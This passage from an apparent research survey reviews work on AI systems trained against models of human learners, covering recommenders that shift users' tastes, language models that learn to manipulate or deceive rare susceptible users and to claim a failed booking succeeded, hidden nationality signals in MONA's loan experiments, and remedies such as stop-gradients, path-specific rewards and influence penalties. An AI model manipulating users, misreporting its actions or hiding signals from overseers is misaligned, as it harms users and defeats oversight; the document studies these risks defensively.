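Fitted models of people are crude, and *Deep mechanism design* describes a circular problem in building them. Researchers need a good model of people to train a policy, but they can only fit the model to behaviour under earlier policies. The trained policy then pushes people into situations that the data used to fit the model did not cover. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason.

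The choice of model can matter a lot. When the researchers trained an adversary against a simulated Q-learner instead, it got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time. Against the network fitted to people, the same adversary's rate was only 58.1%. The adversary trained on that network reached only 55.2% against the Q-learner. A policy can therefore exploit a textbook model of human learning and still have little influence on people.

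The result also fell from 76.4% with the fitted network to 70% with real people. Part of this gap may come from differences between the group that supplied the data and the group that took the test.

Other evidence is more favourable. Koster and colleagues' virtual players predicted how people would respond to the condensed formula, although their training data contained no games with it. Balaguer and colleagues' one-number simulated participants were enough to train a planner that worked on people. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* trained a planner for a network of cooperating people. That planner also learned by trial and error, using bots hand-built from simple probability functions.

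These differences make sense if the accuracy required depends on the goal. A planner that rewards contributing needs people to respond to a simple incentive, and most models predict that correctly. An adversary that hides rewards where someone won't look has to predict individual choices. Teaching falls in between, since Tian and colleagues used one average model for everybody but warned that people who learn in unusual ways might need their own. They also pointed out that if the model omits a bias people have, such as short-sightedness, fitting the model will distort its estimates of their beliefs to compensate. The robot could then influence people in ways nobody intended.

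Researchers can also refit the model as they collect new data. Koster and colleagues added the data from their early experiments and trained a new planner. It produced more than the condensed formula, but with greater inequality. *Deep mechanism design* describes a project that started with a random planner and alternated between collecting votes, fitting virtual players and retraining. After about seven rounds, people preferred its planner to strong alternatives designed by researchers. This comes closer to shaping real people over time, because each round of training uses data on how people reacted to the previous one.

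### Whether people notice and resist

People could defeat such a system by working out what it is doing. The experiments so far give little sign of this, but most were short. In Tian and colleagues' study, people who had improved didn't realise it. They reported no difference between the two arms in ease of control (p = 0.69) or in how well they understood the robot (p = 0.30).

Koster and colleagues ran the best test of longer exposure. They had groups play three games in a row and told them that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The trained planner's advantage grew, with players under it producing more in the third game than in the first and those under proportional sharing producing less. But this planner was acting in the players' interest, so they had no reason to resist. The result can't show what would happen if people had three games to discover that a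 system was exploiting them.

In the third experiment, players preferred the condensed formula to the retrained planner, even though the planner earned them more. They found the formula fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained the formula to them but had told them only the planner's aim, so part of the preference may reflect the explanation.

The choice competition shows that people can lose rewards by failing to resist. Those who faced the winning rule found about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than someone choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Exploring more would probably have helped, but the rule made exploration look unrewarding.

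These results don't show that similar methods would work as well outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of published "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. After correction for the tendency to publish only successes, the estimated average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 in the competition. The competition's algorithm controlled everything participants could learn about the two options. Few real systems have that much control, although a feed or chatbot that someone uses for hours a day may come closer than a nudge such as a canteen poster.

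*Deep mechanism design* raises a form of resistance that these experiments did not test. People who know that a system will learn from their behaviour might try to shape its learning in turn, by acting differently during data collection to change the final policy.

### Systems that change what people want

In the experiments above, people wanted money or a working robot arm throughout. A system can also gain by changing people's goals, even if nobody asks it to. Tian and colleagues showed this with a simulated person who wanted to put an object in one of three trays but had not noticed that only one had room. The robot's reward depended on using the right tray and interfering as little as possible, not on changing the person's mind. A robot that planned with a model of human learning still pushed hard at the start until the person's goal changed, because it could then interfere less for the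 rest of the task. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed pushed less, failed to change it and ended up carrying out the person's commands.

Recommender systems have the same incentive on a larger scale, because users whose tastes are easy to satisfy click more. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. The recommenders learned by trial and error how to influence these users. The researchers also fitted a model to records of past interactions, used it to predict how a new recommender would shift preferences, and penalised shifts outside a range they considered safe. Recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The researchers knew the simulated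 users' true preferences, whereas a company would have to infer its users' preferences from clicks.

Language models can learn to influence people more selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. The models again learned by trial and error, with no gradient through the users. Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

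A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose an honest reply gets an average rating of 0.7 from all users, while a manipulative one gets 1 from the susceptible 2% and 0 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating to 0.02. Manipulating only the susceptible users would raise it from 0.7 to 0.706, which a company would hardly notice. But training rewards each conversation separately, and the gain in conversations with susceptible users is 0.3. A model that can tell the users apart therefore has a strong incentive to treat them differently, however rare the susceptible ones are.

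This is a less complete form of shaping than the trust game. The simulated users differed in how they responded, but they didn't have to learn anything for the model to benefit. The danger would be greater if manipulation also made users more susceptible to it later, because a system trained on long-term approval would then gain from changing them.

### Teaching and manipulation

The same training procedure can produce a teacher or a manipulator. Dezfouli and colleagues got an exploiter and a fair partner by changing one objective. One way to distinguish them is by their effect on the person. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) says that an agent that gains by influencing someone's action has an incentive to manipulate if the influence leaves that person worse off, and an incentive to cooperate if it leaves them better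 off.

Ward's definition requires a baseline for comparison, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. The winning rule in the choice competition left people no worse off than choosing at random would have, but probably worse off than if they had explored. The definition also ignores the method of influence. Tian and colleagues' robot showed people an exaggerated version of the arm's bias without telling them. Because the people benefited, Ward's definition counts this as cooperation, but someone who objects to influence that people can't detect might disagree.

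In the robot arm example, the target θ* was the arm's real behaviour, so anyone could check whether people had moved closer to it. In the tray example, the target was the goal that the robot's designers considered best. That goal also depended on a fact, that the other trays were full, and telling the person this would have been enough. For a taste in music or a political opinion, there may be no such fact, and a system that moves people towards θ* is then moving them towards what its designer chose.

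Preferences that change under influence create a deeper problem because they leave the objective undefined. Suppose a reader gets 5 units of enjoyment from an essay and 3 from a quiz. After months of quizzes, the reader gets 2 from an essay and 6 from a quiz. Judged by the original tastes, each quiz is 2 units worse than an essay, but the reader now enjoys quizzes more than they ever enjoyed essays. "Maximise the reader's enjoyment" has no definite meaning until someone decides which tastes count. Always using the original tastes would count much of education as harmful, since education also changes what people enjoy. Using the later ones would reward a system for creating whatever tastes are easiest to satisfy.

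In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be of much use. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. A designer can still ask narrower questions, such as whether the person agreed to be taught and whether they would object if they learned how they were taught, but the designer can't answer these with a reward function alone.

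Ward considered a different remedy, for a case where several AI systems each serve a different person. Each system learns what its own person wants by watching what people do. In Ward's example, two people want different mixtures of two vaccines, and each has an AI system that makes them. One system can poison the other person so that they give no feedback, which changes what the other system learns to make. Ward proposed having every system assume that all people want similar things. Each system can then learn what its own person wants from the other person's choices, so it gains more by observing those choices than by interfering with them.

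The protection depends on the system remaining uncertain. In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah objected that it is temporary at best, because a system that has learned all it can about its own person's wishes gains nothing more from observing others. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption, which may also be false. It could even encourage a system to interrogate people for information.

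Ward also proved that manipulation can destroy the evidence needed to detect it. If a manipulator can make people behave however it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what they want, then an observer can learn nothing about their preferences from their behaviour. An observer who can't tell whether someone has been manipulated faces the same uncertainty, even if no manipulation happened. In practice, manipulators have less control and the loss is smaller, but the problem affects the procedure that this section began with. A company that fits its next model to clicks on its last recommender only has choices that people made under that recommender's influence, which are a poor guide to what they would have wanted without it.

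## Deciding whether gradients may pass through a model of the learner

A designer who trains a system against a model of a person or another AI system has to decide whether the system may gain by changing whoever is being modeled. In gradient-based training, whether the system learns to do this can depend on a single stop-gradient.

### Tracing the path

Let p be the system's output, h the learner's state after seeing it, and L the system's loss. The state h might be a belief, a skill, a taste or another network's parameters. If the loss depends on both p and h, its full derivative is

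dL/dp = ∂L/∂p + (∂L/∂h)(dh/dp)

The product is the shaping term in Sane and colleagues' general theorem. A stop-gradient on h removes this term and leaves ∂L/∂p. The model still predicts the learner's response, and the loss still uses that prediction, but the gradient omits the system's effect on the response.

A designer can find such a path by starting at the loss and working back through everything that affects it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. A system can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to its reward.

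A recommender's choice of article affects whether the user clicks now, and the recommender has to learn about that effect to do its job. The choice also affects the user's tastes, and through them later clicks. A stop-gradient on the whole user model would remove both effects from the gradient, so the designer has to block only the path from the choice to the user's tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call states like the user's tastes "delicate" because it is hard to specify what they should be and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm.

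*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning against a learned model of user engagement. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the model predicted much less interest in related items. When a simulator responds to history this way, an agent that maximises engagement over many steps could gain by influencing what goes into that history.

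A stop-gradient in the code does not guarantee that the shaping signal has been removed. One version of Sane and colleagues' method calculates how much a change in the observers' beliefs would be worth, applies a stop-gradient to the result, and then uses that value to weight an ordinary policy update, so the signal still affects the policy.

A numerical check is more reliable. The designer changes the output slightly, reruns the model of the learner and records how much the loss changes, then repeats the calculation with the learner's response held at its old value. The training gradient matches the first result if gradients pass through the model of the learner, and the second if they are blocked.

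This check can't detect an influence that the model leaves out. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies yes-or-no outcomes whose probability depends on both the case and the prediction made about it, and proposes intervention testing to detect such outcomes. A simple test would show randomly chosen predictions for similar cases and compare the outcomes.

### A forecast that changes what it predicts

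Suppose a system publishes a forecast p of the probability that a reader will take some action. The reader starts with a belief of 0.4, moves halfway towards the forecast, and then acts with a probability equal to the new belief:

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

The system's loss is the squared error of its forecast, which is (1 − p)² if the reader acts and p² otherwise. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

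The term (p − q)² measures the error in the forecast. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the reader is, and is largest when q is one half. If the forecast can't affect q, the system can reduce only the error, so its best forecast is p = q. A score with this property is called "proper".

With a stop-gradient on q, the slope of the expected loss is 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.4. Training therefore settles at p = 0.4, where the reader acts with probability 0.4 and the forecast is accurate.

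If gradients pass through the model of the reader, the slope also includes the forecast's effect on the loss through the reader, which is (1 − 2p) × 0.5, or 0.5 − p. The total slope is 0.1 for every forecast p. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p, so training lowers p until it reaches 0.

| | Forecast | Chance that the reader acts | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
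| Path blocked | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Path open | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The open-path forecast is wrong by 0.2, but it makes the reader easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error adds. The two gradients differ in the numerical check, where raising p from 0.40 to 0.41 increases the expected loss by 0.001 if the reader responds, but by only 0.0001 if q stays fixed.

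For a reader with starting belief b, the expected loss is b/2 + (0.5 − b)p, so training pushes the forecast p toward 1 if b is above 0.5 and toward 0 if it is below. If the reader starts at 0.6, training raises the forecast to 1, and the reader then acts with probability 0.8. A system that gave each reader a separate forecast would push people on either side of 0.5 further apart.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when a forecast influences the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to an accurate forecast. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

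Blocking the path leads to an accurate forecast in the example, but an accurate forecast can still do harm. Suppose a bank's published failure forecast, p, makes depositors withdraw their money, so that the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Blocked training settles at p = 0.5, which is accurate, but publishing that forecast raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%. Open-path training that starts below 0.5 would lower the forecast to 0 and leave the chance of failure at 10%. If it started above 0.5, it would raise the forecast to 1 and the chance of failure to 90%.

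Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of an epidemic. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. They suggest forecasting the outcome separately for each response, which here means few cases with distancing and many without. These conditional forecasts can be accurate if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else influences both. But the forecaster still has a reason to influence which response people choose.

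*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with two actions. Action A produces a decision-maker's preferred outcome half the time, and action B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected score under a standard logarithmic rule is −0.69. If the forecaster says that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses B, and the forecaster's honest prediction for B scores −0.56 in expectation, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

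### Finding the influence without derivatives

A stop-gradient affects only derivatives, and many training methods don't need a derivative through the learner. Suppose the forecasting system tries random forecasts around an average m and makes the ones that score well more likely. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1m, so a policy gradient lowers m, following the same slope of 0.1 as open-path training. A stop-gradient on the reader wouldn't change this, because the system learns from scores that already include the reader's response.

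Selecting among trained forecasters can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains several with the gradient path blocked, and their forecasts vary randomly between 0.35 and 0.45. The expected loss is 0.235 at the bottom of this range and 0.245 at the top. If the developer keeps the forecasters with the lowest losses, this favours those that discourage the reader from acting, even though no gradient step rewarded them for it.

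*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether changing the training method, but not the objective, could produce such influence. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. An incentive to cause one is "hidden" if the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it. The main method it tested was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

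In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number removed all randomness from the other at the next step, which lowered the later loss. Systems trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, but those trained with population-based training often did when the population was large.

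In the other test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward at the next step by one point. The learning rule counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. Agents trained with this rule alone defected, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent.

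Krueger and colleagues found two explanations, each sufficient on its own. One is that an outer training loop spanning several steps rewards agents for investing in later steps. When the researchers replaced selection with a policy gradient on the total reward over several steps, cooperation still appeared, but it disappeared when the total covered only one step.

The other explanation is that cooperation tends to coincide with high current rewards, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too. A Q-learner that valued only the current reward, with no outer loop, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only with an artificial first memory and a fixed starting state, so the result shows only that the effect is possible.

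Another experiment used a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and came back more often when the articles suited them. The recommender was a small network that learned only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training that selected for accuracy improved its predictions faster, but also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those with population-based training changed interests more only above about 60% accuracy. A designer who tested only weak recommenders could therefore miss this effect.

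Krueger and colleagues' remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes its environment, another learner gets the benefit. Swapping mostly removed the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests but did little in the recommender, where the users in different copies diverged.

These experiments use very simple environments, but the language models that Williams and colleagues trained to win simulated users' approval also learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

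### Removing the influence from the reward

When a system learns by trial and error, the designer has to block the path in the reward itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt do this by calculating the reward as if the delicate state had developed under some default behaviour. In the forecasting example, the designer would score p against what the reader would have done without a forecast. The expected loss becomes (p − 0.4)² + 0.24, so even a trial-and-error learner settles at 0.4.

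In the bank example, the same method gives a forecast of 0.1, the chance of failure without a warning. Publishing this forecast raises the chance to 0.18, so it is slightly wrong but does much less damage than the accurate forecast of 0.5.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested three versions of this method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender. All three slowed the change in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Tastes still changed, because even random recommendations alter them in this simulation. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are also harmless.

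The method also requires the designer to know how the learner would have developed under the default behaviour. Experiments alone can't determine this beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions. If the simulator is wrong, the system may aim for the wrong target, but it still gains nothing by changing the learner.

For forecasts, Hudson proposes having several systems compete. Each system's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so a system gains nothing by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then chooses the best action in every equilibrium, assuming all the systems know the true probabilities and the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action.

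Hudson also tested this in a simulation with eight possible actions. When gradients could pass through the decision-maker, predictors became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. Hudson then tried to correct predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring a predictor against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient, because any influence on the decision helps both copies equally. Competition between two different predictions from the same model removed the manipulation faster and led to better decisions.

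### Penalising the predicted influence

A designer can also let the gradients pass and penalise the change that the system is likely to cause. If the designer adds λ(q − 0.4)² to the loss in the forecasting example, training settles at p = 0.4 − 0.2/λ for λ ≥ 0.5. With λ = 1, the forecast is 0.2 and the reader acts with probability 0.3. A larger penalty reduces the influence further but never removes all of it.

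How well the penalty works depends on how accurately the designer's model predicts readers' responses. If the model assumes that readers move a quarter of the way towards a forecast instead of half, the penalty for any given forecast is only a quarter as large. With λ = 1, a system that learns from real readers would then lower its forecast to 0, just as it would with no penalty.

Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommenders show that a penalty can have drawbacks. Their combined score adds three measures: engagement, how well the chosen items matched users' original tastes, and how well they matched the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations.

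| Recommender | Engagement | Match with original tastes | Match with tastes under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and more than doubled the combined score. Part of this improvement is expected because the penalised recommenders were trained on the combined score.

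The results in the table rely on exact knowledge of the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained recommenders on a fitted user model, the model estimated the penalised recommender's combined score accurately, at 15.15 against a true value of 15.52. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it greatly underestimated the harm from the manipulative, unpenalised one.

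Predicting influence on real people is harder. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured changes in people's beliefs over 1,035 conversations with language models. Leading models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for at most a quarter of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them. Models could learn to detect manipulative tactics, but their presence didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Penalizing these tactics would therefore be a poor substitute for penalizing influence.

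### Shortening the horizon

A system that ignores future rewards has no incentive to change a learner now for a later gain. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-horizon recommender pushed users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but much less.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to optimise only the reward for its current step, to which an overseer adds approval for steps that seem likely to help later. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the correct decision in the data, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. With MONA, it did not,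 and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

The hidden signals returned when the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval for that summary. The model in training learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen one. If a designer builds a model of the learner into the reward, even a one-step system can gain by influencing that model's response.

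A short horizon also fails to prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. The forecasting system needs only one step to influence its reader. In Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, the model gave a single reply and still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it. Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that a short horizon does not protect against an outer training loop that optimises over a longer horizon.

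MONA's main drawback is that a system can't learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises the strategy's value in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for more capable systems whose plans people may not understand.

### When to leave the path open

All these restrictions can also remove useful influence. Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure in their prisoner's dilemma because the agent was supposed to ignore its future. An agent with the same short horizon would have no reason to reciprocate when playing against other learners.

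Blocking gradients through the learner model can prevent cooperation. LookAhead, which blocks them, mostly led to defection in the prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA pairs cooperated. Language models trained with Advantage Alignment became greedy without the shaping term. But blocking can also prevent harm, as in the tandem game and Chicken, where LOLA agents did badly against each other.

The designer can choose differently for each learner, for example by blocking gradients through models of users while allowing them through models of other companies' agents. This protects people only if influencing those agents doesn't affect people in turn. A seller's system could teach a customer's AI assistant to accept higher prices, which the customer would then pay.

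Some systems are meant to influence people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, the prediction turns out to be wrong. If the designer lets gradients pass through the model of how students respond and trains the system for accuracy, training rewards it for favoring students whose outcomes are certain, including those certain to fail. Training it to raise the graduation rate instead rewards the influence the districts want.

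An explicit goal of this kind makes the influence easier to judge, and the experiments with the robot arm and the shared resource pool suggest that such systems can benefit people. The designer still needs to measure the effect on the people or systems being influenced, using data other than the training reward. For the school, that could mean comparing the graduation rates of students who received a prediction and similar students who didn't, and checking that schools hadn't raised the rate by lowering their standards.
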